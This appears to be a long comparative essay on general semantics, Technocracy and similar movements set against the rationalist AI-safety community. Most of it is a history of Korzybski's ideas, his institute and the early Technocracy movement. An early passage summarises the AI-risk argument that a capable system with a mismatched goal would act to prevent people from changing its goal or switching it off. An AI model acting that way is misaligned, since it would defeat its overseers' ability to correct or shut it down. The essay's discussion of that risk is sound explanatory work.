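# General Semantics, Technocracy and Similar Movements Compared with the Rationalist AI Safety Community

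## What the movements promised and how they can be compared

General semantics, Technocracy, Objectivism and Dianetics were twentieth-century movements, centred on the United States, whose founders blamed society's troubles on faulty thinking and offered a method to correct it. Since 2006 a community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong has made a similar offer. Its members, who call themselves rationalists, also helped found the field of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The older movements have lost most of their standing, and several writers, some of them rationalists, have asked whether rationalists should take that history as a warning.

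Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States, set out general semantics in *Science and Sanity* (1933) and in 1938 founded an institute in Chicago to teach it, according to the Institute of General Semantics' *Alfred Korzybski*. He wanted to train people not to confuse words with the things they stand for, and his image for the difference, the map and the territory, is still in common use. The SF Encyclopedia's *General Semantics* dates the movement's peak to the 1940s and 1950s.

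The Technocracy movement grew out of the Technical Alliance, a group of engineers and scientists that Howard Scott formed in New York in 1919. It became famous in the winter of 1932–33. Scott's organisation, Technocracy Inc., wanted engineers to run the economy of North America by measuring energy instead of money. The Technocrats called an economy of money and markets the "price system", a phrase they took from the economist Thorstein Veblen.

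Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) was her fullest fictional presentation of Objectivism, her philosophy of reason, self-interest and unregulated capitalism. Her associate Nathaniel Branden taught the philosophy in lecture courses from 1958. Dianetics began with a 1950 book by the science fiction writer L. Ron Hubbard, who promised that guided recollection would clear away the buried memories that distort people's thinking. Within a few years he had moved on to Scientology.

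The rationalist community began on Overcoming Bias, a blog that opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. His essays on reasoning, the Sequences, became the community's shared texts. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. The name "rationalist" has no connection with rationalism in the history of philosophy.

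### Why a community about reasoning took up AI

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems do serious and perhaps irreversible harm, up to the extinction of humanity. People may misuse such systems, but Yudkowsky worried most about harm that nobody intends. Suppose engineers build a system far better than people at planning and invention, and give it a goal that only roughly matches what they want. The system would pursue the goal it was given, and people who noticed the mismatch would try to change the goal or switch the system off. Either step would stop the system from reaching its goal, so a capable enough system would act to prevent them.

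Yudkowsky was working on AI before he wrote the Sequences. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which soon turned to this problem. Good reasoning mattered here because engineers usually learn from their failures, and a catastrophe on this scale might leave nobody to learn from it. People would have to judge the danger in advance, largely from arguments, and psychologists had collected much evidence that people judge unfamiliar risks badly. In 2009 he gave a talk in New York called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". According to a report in The New Atlantis (2009), he opened by describing several common errors. One was the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more likely when it has more details, although each added detail can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. The reporter thought the example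 ridiculous, because "plausible" does not mean "probable" and listeners may be answering a different question.

LessWrong still combines the two interests. Its welcome page still recommends the Sequences as its core text, and the team that runs the site says its main motive is to make powerful AI turn out well.

### The promise in three steps

The movements share a three-step claim: society fails because people think badly, ordinary people can learn a method that corrects their thinking, and society will correct itself once enough of them have learned it.

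The founders stated the first step explicitly. In *Manhood of Humanity*, Korzybski (1921) wrote that engineers know "that wrong methods are alone responsible for disastrous results", and he proposed a science of "Human Engineering" on that basis. By 1933 he had traced the wrong methods to language. *Who Are the Friends of Semantics?*, a hostile article by Wohlstetter and White (1939) in Partisan Review, quotes his claim that the older systems of language led inevitably to family strife, revolutions, world wars and general unemployment. It also quotes Stuart Chase, whose bestseller *The Tyranny of Words* (1938) popularised such ideas, and who blamed the Supreme Court crisis of 1937 chiefly on vague legal phrases such as "due process".

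The Technocrats aimed the same charge at the country's leaders. In *Introduction to Technocracy* (Ackerman, Ward and colleagues, 1933), the architect Frederick Ackerman complained that people still reasoned with "habits of thought" from pagan antiquity and the medieval guilds. He wrote that statesmen and economists explained the Depression through ownership and prices and ignored how fast industry's use of energy was growing. Yudkowsky published his version, *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, on 12 March 2009, in the first days of LessWrong. According to the site's summary, every particular failure of social rationality has a larger and more general failure behind it. He compared religion to the dead canary in a coal mine, because removing the canary does nothing about the gas.

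The movements' methods had little in common. Korzybski taught "delayed reactions", which Cole and Pelaprat (2017) describe as a way for people to avoid misinterpretation. Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* begins with a strict definition of a fact (the close agreement of a series of observations of the same phenomenon) and a warning that the work would not be "a great deal of fun". Its 22 lessons start with matter, energy and thermodynamics and reach the price system only at lesson 15. Members were to study in seminars with no teacher. Yudkowsky described his method by asking what one could teach people, without ever mentioning religion, that would raise their general standard of reasoning until religion went under.

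How firmly each movement held the third step is less clear. Korzybski certainly held it. He foresaw a new era of "human general adjustment, agreement, and cooperation", though only "as far as the white race is concerned", a limit that Wohlstetter and White objected to. Weiss, a later editor of the general semantics journal *ETC.*, expressed the hope more generously, saying that humanity could rise to greater heights if everyone used the method and ethics of science. But S. I. Hayakawa, the movement's best-known populariser after Chase, denied in 1939 that semanticists believed they could save the world. The evidence for the rationalists is thinner still. A LessWrong user who posts as bc4026bd4aaa5b7fe (2023) called *Raising the Sanity Waterline* "something of a mission statement" for the movement, but that is only one reader's judgement.

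Critics found the weak link in this chain early. *Semantics*, published in Partisan Review in 1938, accepted that muddled thinking delays solutions and that clear language helps people discuss cancer or unemployment. But it argued that biologists and economists still have to find the causes, and may fail however clearly they think. On this view, a general method of thinking can remove some obstacles to knowledge, but the knowledge itself has to come from work on the particular subject.

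### Where the cases differ

General semantics tried to change individuals. It promised that a student who learned to pause over a word would quarrel less and judge better, and that society would benefit as many such changes added up. Objectivism and Dianetics also began with the individual reader or patient.

Technocracy fits the three steps less well. Scott defined it in *The Technocrats Magazine* (1933) as "government by science" and denied that the word implied dictatorship by technicians. His followers wanted to replace existing institutions, but they did not expect better thinking to bring them down. According to the *Study Course*, "The Price System destroys itself." Training was meant to prepare a "self-disciplined" mass movement to run the continent's industry when the collapse came. The plan therefore depended on an economic forecast being right, however well the movement's members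 were trained.

The rationalists trained individuals, as Korzybski did, but also worked on one specific danger, and they could succeed at one and fail at the other. CFAR's workshops might not improve anyone's judgement even if the warnings about AI prove sound, or the training might work well and the people it produced might still be wrong about AI. General semantics never staked its credibility on a single external event in this way, while Technocracy staked almost all of its credibility on one.

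### Who has drawn the comparison

Nuño Sempere, in *Why do social movements fail* (2019), called general semantics "the previous rationality movement" and asked why it had failed, so that rationalists and effective altruists could avoid the same end. He compared Yudkowsky with Korzybski and CFAR with the Institute of General Semantics, and proposed eight possible causes of the failure, from infighting over money to courses that did not work. He had limited his time on the analysis, and at the end he wondered whether hiring a historian would be worthwhile.

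The programmer Eric Raymond told the story with pride in *Rationalism before the Sequences* (2021). He is about twenty years older than Yudkowsky and had looked for ways to think better since the 1960s, in a mood he summed up as "intelligence can save us!" He regarded general semantics as an honourable ancestor of the rationalist community, though he thought some of its ideas were dated and its founder, Korzybski, wrote terribly. In his view, Yudkowsky shared Korzybski's ambition to create a teachable system and carried it further. Raymond is sympathetic to the community and, in *Me and Less Wrong*, called himself a "fellow-traveler and ally" without being part of it.

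A third writer, in the LessWrong post *Time Binders*, said that Korzybski's goal of a science of human engineering was neglected until Yudkowsky took it up. One commenter asked whether Korzybski was really an ancestor or "more like a slightly crazy elder sibling". If Yudkowsky took ideas from Korzybski, even through science fiction, some of the likeness between their movements is inherited and would exist whether or not they were heading for the same fate. If he arrived at the ideas separately, the likeness is better evidence that projects of this type tend to take a certain form.

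Writers more often compare Technocracy with groups other than the rationalists. *Technocracy 2.0* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2026) finds its descendants among Silicon Valley executives such as Alex Karp of Palantir, who wants the technology industry and the state to merge. Rationalists have influence in the same industry, but most have never proposed that engineers should govern.

### Four questions for every case

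"Failure" is too loose a word for comparing these movements, because whether a movement failed depends on what one wanted from it. Cole and Pelaprat, for instance, found that general semantics still had its own society and journal and some influence on psychotherapy, education and science fiction, but was absent from the mainstream of academic communication departments.

Four narrower questions suit all the movements. The first is what became of the organisations, including whether they kept their members, money and leadership after the founder had gone. The second is how the movement lost credibility, if it did, whether through a failed forecast, a scandal, a leader's false credentials, or specialists who examined the work and found it poor. The third is how closed the group became, in the sense that members read, cited, hired and trusted mainly one another. The most closed are high-control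 groups, which govern their members' beliefs, time, money or relationships to an unusual degree. The fourth is what survived, with or without the movement's name on it. The answers can differ within one movement, since its organisation can outlast all its useful ideas, or its ideas can pass into general use while the people who first taught them go bankrupt.

### The problem of choosing comparators

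Sempere opened his essay by saying that he would look at two movements which he thought had failed. The choice makes sense for someone in search of warnings, but it weakens any forecast. Take some feature F, such as a dominating founder. To learn whether F is a sign of failure, one has to compare how common it is in the two groups:

P(F | failed) ÷ P(F | succeeded)

A sample of failed movements can show how common a trait is among failures, but not how common it is among successes. Suppose that 80 per cent of failed movements had a dominating founder. If 80 per cent of successful movements had one too, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and having such a founder is no evidence either way about whether a movement will fail.

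The cases are also few, and they overlap. Korzybski's close ally in the early 1920s was Walter Polakov, an industrial engineer. *Korzybski* (Kodish, 2014) recounts that Polakov had worked closely with Henry Gantt. Gantt had led the New Machine, a short-lived group of reforming engineers that was one of Technocracy's forerunners. Charles Steinmetz, the electrical engineer, read the manuscript of *Manhood of Humanity* and belonged to Scott's Technical Alliance. Stuart Chase also belonged to the Alliance, long before he wrote *The Tyranny of Words*. General semantics and Technocracy look like products of one circle of engineers in New York, so counting them as independent trials of an idea would overstate the evidence.

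A movement can resemble one that was wrong without being wrong itself. The critics who coined the acronym TESCREAL grouped rationalism with effective altruism, longtermism and several older futurist movements. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* grants that the idea is at its best when pointing out the philosophical underpinnings of many Silicon Valley conversations. But a premise that these movements share can still be true. M. King Hubbert co-founded Technocracy Inc., and in 1956, as a geologist, he forecast that oil production in the mainland United States would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss his forecast because of his past in Technocracy.

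A movement's style has some bearing on how much to trust it. Outsiders who cannot check an argument have to rely on the people who make it, and a closed group with a revered founder is worse at catching its own errors. Evidence that rationalists are insular is therefore a fair reason to discount what they say on their own authority, but a much weaker reason to discount an argument or experiment that outsiders can check.

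A fairer sample would include movements that began in similar conditions and did better. In 1939, Wohlstetter and White contrasted Korzybski with the logicians Rudolf Carnap and Alfred Tarski and with the Unity of Science Movement, a group of philosophers and scientists who also wanted to clear up confusions of language. This group and the two logicians did slow technical work, mostly in logic, mathematics and physics, and had not yet produced concrete studies of society. The movement's encyclopedia never got much beyond its introductory volumes, but the logic entered the universities and is still studied there. Sempere's essay includes two more candidates, the Spanish Enlightenment and Stoicism. The Spanish reformers lost their political battle and went into exile, but the Royal Spanish Academy and the Prado still exist. Sempere suggests that Stoicism survives because readers of Marcus Aurelius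 keep finding his book useful.

None of these covers the half of the rationalist project that concerns a specific danger. Comparisons for that half should include people who gave warnings, both good and bad, such as the physicists who started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The sample should also include movements that vanished too quickly to attract essays. The Utopian Society of America, which drew on Technocracy, claimed more than 500,000 members in 1934, most of them in Los Angeles, and dissolved in 1936.

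## General semantics: its method, its institutes and its decline

General semantics attracted fewer people than the half a million members the Utopian Society claimed, but it lasted much longer. The institute Korzybski founded in 1938 still exists and sells his books. The movement declined over about fifty years, and any explanation of the decline depends partly on whether its method was any good.

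The name causes some confusion because linguists use "semantics" for the study of meaning in language. Korzybski, as Cole and Pelaprat explain, was interested in how people react to whole events, and words were only one kind of event. Flinching at a spider and flinching at the word "spider" are both what he called semantic reactions, and he thought people could retrain them.

### Time-binding

Korzybski, a native of Warsaw, served in the intelligence department of a Russian army during the First World War. Later, in the United States, he promoted war bonds and spoke to miners to encourage coal production, according to Strate (2016). After the war he wanted to know why engineers' structures usually stay up, while political and economic systems keep collapsing into wars and depressions.

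Korzybski's first book, *Manhood of Humanity*, began by defining the human being. He sorted living things by what they "bind". Plants bind chemistry, because they turn sunlight into chemical energy and store it. Animals bind space, because they use that energy to move about. Humans do this too, but they also learn from earlier generations, add to that knowledge and pass it on. He called this capacity time-binding.

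He compared the three classes to geometrical dimensions. A line five units long, a square built on it and a cube built on the square measure 5, 25 and 125, each in a different unit. An engineer who confused the units would wreck a building. He thought planning a society on the theory that humans are animals was the same sort of mistake.

Time-binding also had a formula. If one generation makes progress P, and each later generation multiplies the progress of the one before by a ratio R, then the progress made T generations on is

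P × Rᵀ

If R is 2, ten generations bring a 1,024-fold increase. Korzybski believed that science and technology grew exponentially like this, while law, ethics and politics advanced by only a small amount each generation. He thought the gap between them widened until a war or revolution broke out.

He had no measurements to support the formula, and the dimensions are only an analogy, although he called his definitions "mathematically correct". He was right that people accumulate knowledge across generations on a scale that no other species approaches. He then wanted to know why people built on the past so much better in engineering than in politics. He spent the next twelve years on this question, part of that time studying psychiatric methods at St. Elizabeths Hospital in Washington, and published his answer in 1933. He argued that engineers think in mathematics, which is similar in structure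 to the things they work on, while everyone else thinks in ordinary language, which lacks that similarity.

### Abstracting and the structural differential

Korzybski's main teaching aid, which he called the structural differential, was older than the book. In *Historical Note on the Structural Differential*, a talk he recorded in 1947, he described preparing to address an audience at the New School for Social Research in New York in the early 1920s. The philosopher John Dewey and the behaviourist John Watson dominated the school, and both thought it "bunk" to say that people are not animals. Korzybski said a diagram came to him in a flash while he was straining to find a way to explain himself. He later had it made into a hanging model that students could handle.

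The top of the model is a parabola with a ragged upper edge to show that it extends forever. It represents the event, the physical process that scientists describe in terms of atoms and electrons. The holes in it represent the event's characteristics, which are too many to list. Strings run from some of the holes to a disc below, which represents the object a person sees and touches. Other strings hang loose to represent the characteristics the senses miss. More strings run from the disc to a tag shaped like a luggage label, which represents the object's name or description. Further tags hang below it for statements about the description, statements about those statements, and so on.

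When someone looks at an apple, the event is a mass of molecules in constant change, the object is something round and red, and the label is the word "apple". A lower label might be "apples are good for you", and one below that "people who eat fruit live longer". Korzybski called every step down the model "abstracting", because each step leaves something out.

A separate disc to one side represents the same object as a dog perceives it. Dogs also abstract, and Korzybski used experiments by Ivan Pavlov's followers to show the limit of their ability. Experimenters could train a dog to salivate at a bell that stood for food, and then at a whistle that stood for the bell, but a metronome that stood for the whistle had no effect. When they used acid in the mouth instead of food, the metronome worked too. Korzybski argued that humans have no such limit, because a person can always make another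 statement about the last one. No strings join the event to the dog's disc, because a dog cannot know that it is abstracting.

Korzybski mainly wanted his students to acquire what he called "consciousness of abstracting", which meant remembering, even in the middle of an argument, that every description omits things and that a conclusion is further from the facts than a description. He thought most people had this backwards and trusted their theories over their descriptions and their descriptions over what they could see. To make the point, he had students pinch a finger and notice that the feeling was nothing like any words they could find for it.

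Korzybski's image of the map and the territory makes the same point, because no map can show all of its territory. A perfect map of a place would also have to include the map itself, and a map of that map, and so on, an idea he took from the philosopher Josiah Royce. Languages have the same features, since people can always use words to talk about words. The image made Korzybski famous, but it had a small part in his original reasoning. According to Mapping as Process' *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, he set out these points, immediately applied them to language, and built the rest of his argument without returning to the map.

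### The trouble with "is"

Korzybski thought that European languages hide the difference between the levels, and he called their structure "Aristotelian". He objected chiefly to the verb "to be". *What is Meant by Aristotelian Structure of Language* (Hayakawa, 1948) quotes the central example from *Science and Sanity*, in which we pick up an object and say "this is a pencil". Korzybski held that the sentence is "unconditionally false to facts", because the object in the hand is not a word. He called this use the "is" of identity, and he believed that people who grow up with it learn to mistake words for things.

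His example does not support such a strong conclusion. The verb "to be" has several uses in English, and in "This is a pencil" it puts the object in a class. Nobody who says this believes that the object is a word, and the sentence is true whenever the object belongs with the other things that people call pencils.

The habit he worried about is real, though. Hayakawa had an abstract painting by László Moholy-Nagy on a wall at home, and a visitor kept turning to stare at it, too disturbed to follow the conversation. Finally she went up to it and found a label that read "Space modulator, 1941". "Isn't that nice!" she said, and she never looked at the painting again, though the label had told her almost nothing about it.

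Korzybski's other two objections to Aristotelian language concerned "elementalism" and two-valued thinking. Elementalism is the use of separate words for things that do not occur separately, such as body and mind or space and time. Two-valued thinking allows only two options, so that a statement must be true or false and a person must be for us or against us. Korzybski wanted people to think in degrees of probability instead.

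Korzybski's followers disagreed about how much his method depended on changing language. Bourland promoted E-Prime, a form of English without the verb "to be", and quoted Korzybski's statement that the "is" of identity and related habits make "general adjustment and sanity impossible". But Bourland also noticed that Korzybski and three of his leading followers kept using the forms they warned against. Lewis argues in *Visualization and the Structural Differential* that Korzybski relied mainly on teaching people to picture levels of abstraction, and points out that Korzybski's first two papers on the subject contain nothing about abolishing "is". Lewis's reading is more plausible, because Korzybski continued to use "is" himself.

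### One sentence and five devices

Korzybski offered five small changes to everyday writing and speech. He called them extensional devices, where "extensional" means attending to particular things and observed facts rather than definitions. Kodish notes that Korzybski arrived at this common name only after *Science and Sanity* was published. Kenyon (2007), in *extensional devices*, divides them into three working devices (indexes, dates and "etc.") and two safety devices (quotation marks and hyphens).

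Suppose that a tired parent says: "Teenagers are layabouts, and it's all in the mind."

| Device | What the parent changes | What the change brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | "Teenagers" becomes teenager₁, teenager₂ and so on: in this house, Ann and Ben | All the complaints are about Ben |
| Dating | "Ben" becomes Ben in October 2026 | In July he got up at six for a summer job |
| "Etc." | "Layabout" becomes "stays in bed until eleven, leaves the washing-up, etc." | The list is incomplete, and the missing items may include some in his favour |
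| Quotation marks | "Mind" becomes 'mind' | The word assumes that there is a mind apart from the body |
| Hyphen | 'Mind' becomes "psycho-somatic" | The cause could be bad sleep or an illness as well as his attitude |

The parent ends up with something like "Ben has stayed in bed until eleven on most days this October, etc., and the cause may be psycho-somatic." The new sentence avoids the "is" of identity by reporting what Ben does instead of what he is. Someone could check it, and Ben could answer it without defending all teenagers.

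People can apply the devices to themselves. In *General Semantics Help Sheet*, Johnson dates her own understanding of general semantics, distinguishing what she grasped on 14 January from what she grasped on 14 June. Dating old opinions in the same way might make some of them easier to give up.

But the devices cannot show which generalisations are sound. A smoker who hears that smoking causes lung cancer can reply that smoker₁ is not smoker₂ and that his grandfather smoked until he was ninety. He would be using indexing correctly but would still be wrong about his risk. Someone has to study smokers to find out whether the differences between them affect their risk.

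### Modest claims and very large ones

Few critics have objected to the modest claim for this method, that people argue and judge somewhat better when they ask which case they mean, at what date, and what they have left out. Kodish defends Korzybski on roughly these terms, describing the methods as rules of thumb that help people keep to the facts and reach agreement at a particular time and place. He contrasts them with Leibniz's dream of a perfect language in which two people could settle any dispute by calculation.

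Korzybski himself claimed much more. The front matter of his *Science and Sanity* states that he offers "no panaceas", but it also presents general semantics as a discipline that trains people to use their nervous systems most efficiently and protects "the sanity of the race". In a later summary, *Toward a new general system of evaluation and predictability*, he explained how language and sanity were connected. Hospital psychiatrists test new patients for disorientation by asking who they are, where they are and what the date is, and Korzybski thought that ordinary people suffered from a mild form of it. Someone in Chicago in 1947 might react to a quarrel as if it were one in Seattle in 1926, and go on behaving like a child without knowing why. Korzybski therefore saw indexes and dates as a treatment as well as an aid to clear writing.

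Korzybski reported that an army psychiatrist, Lieutenant Colonel Douglas Kelley, had used the methods on more than 7,000 cases of combat exhaustion in Europe, and that others had used them to treat stuttering, reading difficulties and stage fright. The summary has no figures for soldiers who received another treatment or none, so we can't judge from the 7,000 cases whether the methods worked. Korzybski also announced a new definition of number, which he said showed that infinite numbers of different sizes were fictitious. Mathematicians ignored the definition and still use these numbers, which have been a standard part of set theory since the 1880s.

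Korzybski's argument about engineers also has a gap. He said that bridges stand up because engineers use a language similar in structure to the facts. But governments face two problems that engineers do not, and better language would solve neither. Engineers can test a beam until it breaks, while governments can rarely experiment in this way, and the people they govern change their behaviour in response to plans.

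A critic in Partisan Review made a related point in 1938. Believers in word magic think they can control things by naming them, and the critic said Korzybski held the same belief in reverse when he blamed society's disasters on bad habits of naming. Someone could accept everything useful about indexes and dates and still agree with the critic. The large claims needed their own evidence. Korzybski presented them and the small claims as one system, so a reader who rejected his neurology had reason to distrust his advice about arguments too.

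### The Institute, the Society and the quarrel

The Institute of General Semantics opened with money from Cornelius Crane, heir to a plumbing fortune. Korzybski directed it and taught its seminars, and his closest colleague was the educator M. Kendig. His book *Science and Sanity* was more than 800 pages long, and in 1948 he authorised a volume of selections after teachers complained about the length, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. Most people who encountered his ideas in the 1940s did so through shorter books by other writers.

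The most successful of these was *Language in Action* by S. I. Hayakawa, a young professor of English. He replaced the structural differential with a simpler picture, the "abstraction ladder". Its lowest rung is a particular cow called Bessie, and the rungs above are the terms "Bessie", "cow", "livestock", "farm assets" and "wealth", each of which leaves out more of the cow's characteristics. Korzybski used a contact to help Hayakawa get a Book-of-the-Month Club contract, which made the book a bestseller in 1941. The 1949 revision, *Language in Thought and Action*, became a standard text in American colleges.

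Strate dates the separate Society for General Semantics to 1942 and its journal, *ETC.*, to 1943. Hayakawa, the movement's populariser, edited the journal, while Korzybski, its founder, had his own institute. By 1944 the two men were quarrelling, although Hayakawa at first hid most of his resentment from Korzybski.

Much of the surviving detail comes from Kodish, who takes Korzybski's side. By his account, Hayakawa never sat through a whole seminar, never had the personal interview Korzybski gave his students, and usually fell asleep in the lectures. The Institute's senior members, its Fellows, had to approve each new Fellow unanimously, and early in 1944 Hayakawa blocked Kendig's candidate, Francis Chisholm. Korzybski was a consulting editor of *ETC.* and wanted to see each table of contents in advance, but Hayakawa did not send them. In March 1944 Korzybski wrote to him, "Please don't torture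 me in guessing what you will or may do."

The slights reflected a disagreement about what people needed to learn. Korzybski believed that general semantics was a complete retraining, and that people who read about the ladder would think general semantics was about the meanings of words. Hayakawa thought the simple version was enough. In 1990 an interviewer suggested to Hayakawa that he would not advise anyone to carry general semantics around all the time. He agreed, saying that to do so "you'd have to be more obsessed than I have ever been". He also believed that Korzybski was jealous of his sales.

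Money was also a factor. According to Sempere, *ETC.* was supposed to pass part of its revenue to the Institute, but the arrangement changed at some point. The Institute and the Society were then competing for the same supporters. Hayakawa ran for president of the Society, arguing that it would survive "IGS or no IGS" because "GS is bigger than AK, MK, or any one of us". AK and MK were Korzybski and Kendig.

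In old age, Hayakawa made a more serious charge. He said that some of Korzybski's students had "made a kind of cult out of it" with their teacher's encouragement, and that the Institute's courses were "religious indoctrination". His own experience is poor evidence for this, partly because he had avoided most of the courses. He had also ignored Korzybski's corrections for years, yet Korzybski made him a Fellow, promoted his book and recommended him for a Guggenheim Fellowship. A high-control group would not have tolerated him for so long. Korzybski's students also included academics who used his work in their own university courses, so they were not cut off from outside opinion.

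Korzybski could still be closed to people who disagreed with him. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and the associate editor of *ETC.*, was the sort of scientifically trained ally the Institute most needed, and Korzybski had mostly admired his articles. In 1949 Korzybski read the proofs of a book in which Rapoport called human beings "time-binding animals" and treated Hayakawa's ladder as the basic model of abstracting. Kodish reports that Korzybski told the publisher he had no usable comment, decided that Rapoport was "inaccessible", and never wrote to him about the book.

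### After Korzybski

The Institute moved from Chicago to Connecticut in 1946. Korzybski died there in 1950, and Kendig took over. The seminars, which had usually lasted about three weeks, shrank to twelve days, then eight, and finally single weekends. In a statement that Sempere quotes, the Institute blamed the pace of modern life and said it hoped to return to longer courses soon. By the 1990s it was working from Brooklyn, and in its edition of *Science and Sanity* from those years it told readers that a growing number of schools and universities taught general semantics.

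In 2003 the Institute considered becoming part of Texas Christian University to survive. Instead it merged with the Society, which had begun more than sixty years earlier. Strate dates the merger to 2004. The merged body kept the Institute's name and the Society's journal.

The Institute is now a small publisher and membership organisation. Its website sells Korzybski's books, and *Science and Sanity* reached a sixth edition in 2023. It continued to publish *ETC.* and hold a yearly lecture in Korzybski's memory into the 2020s. When Sempere looked in the autumn of 2019, he could not tell whether the Institute was teaching any courses.

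### Black, Gardner and the replies

The most careful early critic was the philosopher Max Black, who devoted the last chapter of *Language and Philosophy* (1949) to Korzybski. Korzybski put the event, a world of atoms and electrons, at the top of the structural differential. He derived the visible object from the event, and words from the object. Black's first main objection was that physicists infer electrons from things they can see, using a great deal of language and mathematics, so the level that is supposed to come before all the others depends on them. His second was that Korzybski used "abstraction" for things as different as a physical process, such as the brain making an image from the light that an apple reflects, and a decision about words, such as a speaker's choice of "fruit" over "apple".

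Allen Walker Read, a linguist and follower of Korzybski, replied that Black had discovered two of Korzybski's own doctrines and mistaken them for errors. Kodish quotes the reply with approval. Korzybski taught that knowledge is circular, and in the 1947 talk he said that electrons are the highest abstractions of their day, which people read back into nature. He also taught that some words, including "abstraction", mean different things at different levels of abstraction.

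Read showed that Korzybski had noticed these points, but not that they were harmless. Circularity does no damage in a teaching aid that reminds people how much they leave out. It matters more when Korzybski claims that there is one "natural order" of importance, from the event down to the highest inferences, and that people who reverse it are behaving pathologically. If the event is itself an inference, it cannot simply rank above all inferences. Black's criticism therefore damaged Korzybski's theory of sanity but barely affected his advice about everyday arguments.

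Korzybski and Black were on better terms than their dispute suggests. Korzybski had protested against an earlier review by Black, but he readily let Black quote *Science and Sanity* in the chapter. Kendig passed on a student's report that Black cancelled his class on the day Korzybski died, in honour of "a very great man".

Martin Gardner, who later became famous for his mathematical puzzles, was less polite and reached many more readers. His 1952 survey of the pseudosciences of the day, *In the Name of Science*, had a chapter on general semantics and became a classic of scientific scepticism under its later title, *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*. Gardner thought *Science and Sanity* contained a number of sound ideas, but that Korzybski had borrowed them from abler thinkers and mixed them with new jargon and doubtful speculation about neurology and psychiatry.

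Kodish answered Gardner half a century later with *In the Name of Skepticism* (2004), an article in the Institute's bulletin that accused him of misrepresenting general semantics. Korzybski had already conceded a good deal about borrowing in 1941, when he wrote that the separate issues in his work were "not entirely new" and that the new thing was a system simple enough to teach to children. That leaves the question of whether the teaching worked. Gardner was right about the neurology, because Korzybski's lists of successful applications were not evidence that his exercises changed the nervous system in the way he described.

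### Sempere's eight causes

Sempere gives eight possible reasons for the movement's failure: its members fought among themselves, its courses did not work, its charismatic leader died, too few people mastered the system, mastering it was not worth the effort, members had too little to do, others kept rediscovering its insights, and it lacked money.

The infighting certainly happened, but it is a doubtful cause of decline because it was under way by 1944, early in the movement's peak years. Korzybski's death is doubtful for a similar reason, since he died in the middle of those years and the Institute carried on alone for more than half a century. Sempere also says that Hayakawa won power in the movement and then left it to run San Francisco State, but Hayakawa joined the college as a professor in 1955, became its president only in 1968, and edited *ETC.* until 1970. The quarrel and Korzybski's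 death may well have weakened the Institute, but the wider movement kept Hayakawa, its most popular spokesman, for another twenty years.

Lack of money is easier to document but harder to separate from the other causes. Sempere speculates that a millionaire's gift at a crucial moment might have saved the movement. Crane's money had already launched it, and a later gift would have kept the office open and perhaps restored the three-week seminars. But if money ran short because fewer people wanted the courses, the gift would only have postponed the decline.

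The suggestion that members had too little to do is the weakest of the eight, since many hobby societies have survived while offering their members less. Members could write for *ETC.*, join a local chapter, attend a congress or train as instructors, and Sempere lists most of these activities himself. The Institute also posted papers to its members.

An insider identified one of the three causes that concern training. She guessed that she had known about thirty people who had mastered the system to her satisfaction. She thought Korzybski's great error was "not restricting ourselves to training very thoroughly a very few people", who could then have applied the discipline in their own fields and taught others. The movement should have tried to spread the word only after that. She admitted that she had "carried on" the error out of financial necessity. Sempere does not name her, but the remark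 fits Kendig, who took over the Institute and had to pay its bills.

Some evidence supports her complaint. Hayakawa, the movement's best-known teacher, had skipped most of the training, and the courses kept getting shorter. But her remedy would have been hard to afford, because the popular books and short seminars brought in the students who paid for everything else. If only thirty people mastered the system after decades of teaching, it may also be too hard to teach, or there may be little in it to master beyond what an intelligent reader picks up in a weekend.

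To tell these explanations apart, someone would have had to compare graduates of the long seminars, graduates of the short ones and people who had only read Hayakawa. A few teachers did run classroom experiments. But Korzybski had said that no one could expect results if the methods were "merely talked about" and not applied, so his followers could always say that a student who failed to improve had not really applied them. The Institute therefore had no good way to find out whether its courses worked.

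Sempere suspects that general semantics did not give people "superpowers" they could pass on, because the movement would then be in better shape. This does not quite follow, because an organisation can also decline when its method succeeds. Once therapists, teachers and writers have adopted the useful parts, newcomers no longer need the original institute. Sempere lists this as his seventh cause of the decline, and says people now meet the same insights in places such as cognitive behavioural therapy and meditation.

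The best-supported explanation for the decline of general semantics is that people could get its useful ideas elsewhere. Even in the movement's best years, Hayakawa told an audience in Chicago that Korzybski's main contention would not surprise competent linguists. Lady Welby had argued in 1903 that unnoticed assumptions in language make discussion fruitless, and Ogden and Richards later made the same argument at length. Hayakawa thought the new part was the proposal to address the problem with a few simple rules that anyone could learn. Such rules are easy to copy, and people could start putting dates on their opinions without spending three weeks in Connecticut. Only general semantics taught the claims about the nervous system and the sanity of the human race, and those had little support. A LessWrong user who retold Korzybski's first book for other rationalists wrote that perhaps most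 of the good ideas had become so popular that they now looked obvious, and only the wrong ones stood out.

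## Technocracy's rise and loss of credibility, 1919 to 1933

General semantics faded over half a century, but Technocracy went from obscurity to national fame and then to ridicule in about seven months, from June 1932 to January 1933. Howard Scott and his colleagues had been working on its ideas since 1919, and at least one engineer had doubted Scott from their first meeting.

### Veblen and the Technical Alliance

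Thorstein Veblen set out the basic argument for technocracy in 1919 in magazine essays later collected as *The Engineers and the Price System*. He held that business owners often make more money by limiting output. If a mill can sell 100 tons at $3 or 150 tons at $1.80, the smaller output brings in $300 and the larger $270, so the owner earns more by leaving a third of the mill idle. Engineers understood the machinery and had no such reason to limit output, so Veblen proposed that they form a "soviet of technicians", a council that would take over industry from its owners.

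Veblen was in no hurry. *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970) quotes his two conditions for any attempt: a long campaign of inquiry and publicity, and a common understanding between the technicians and the workers in transport and the main industries. He ended by assuring the wealthy that they had no need for alarm "just yet".

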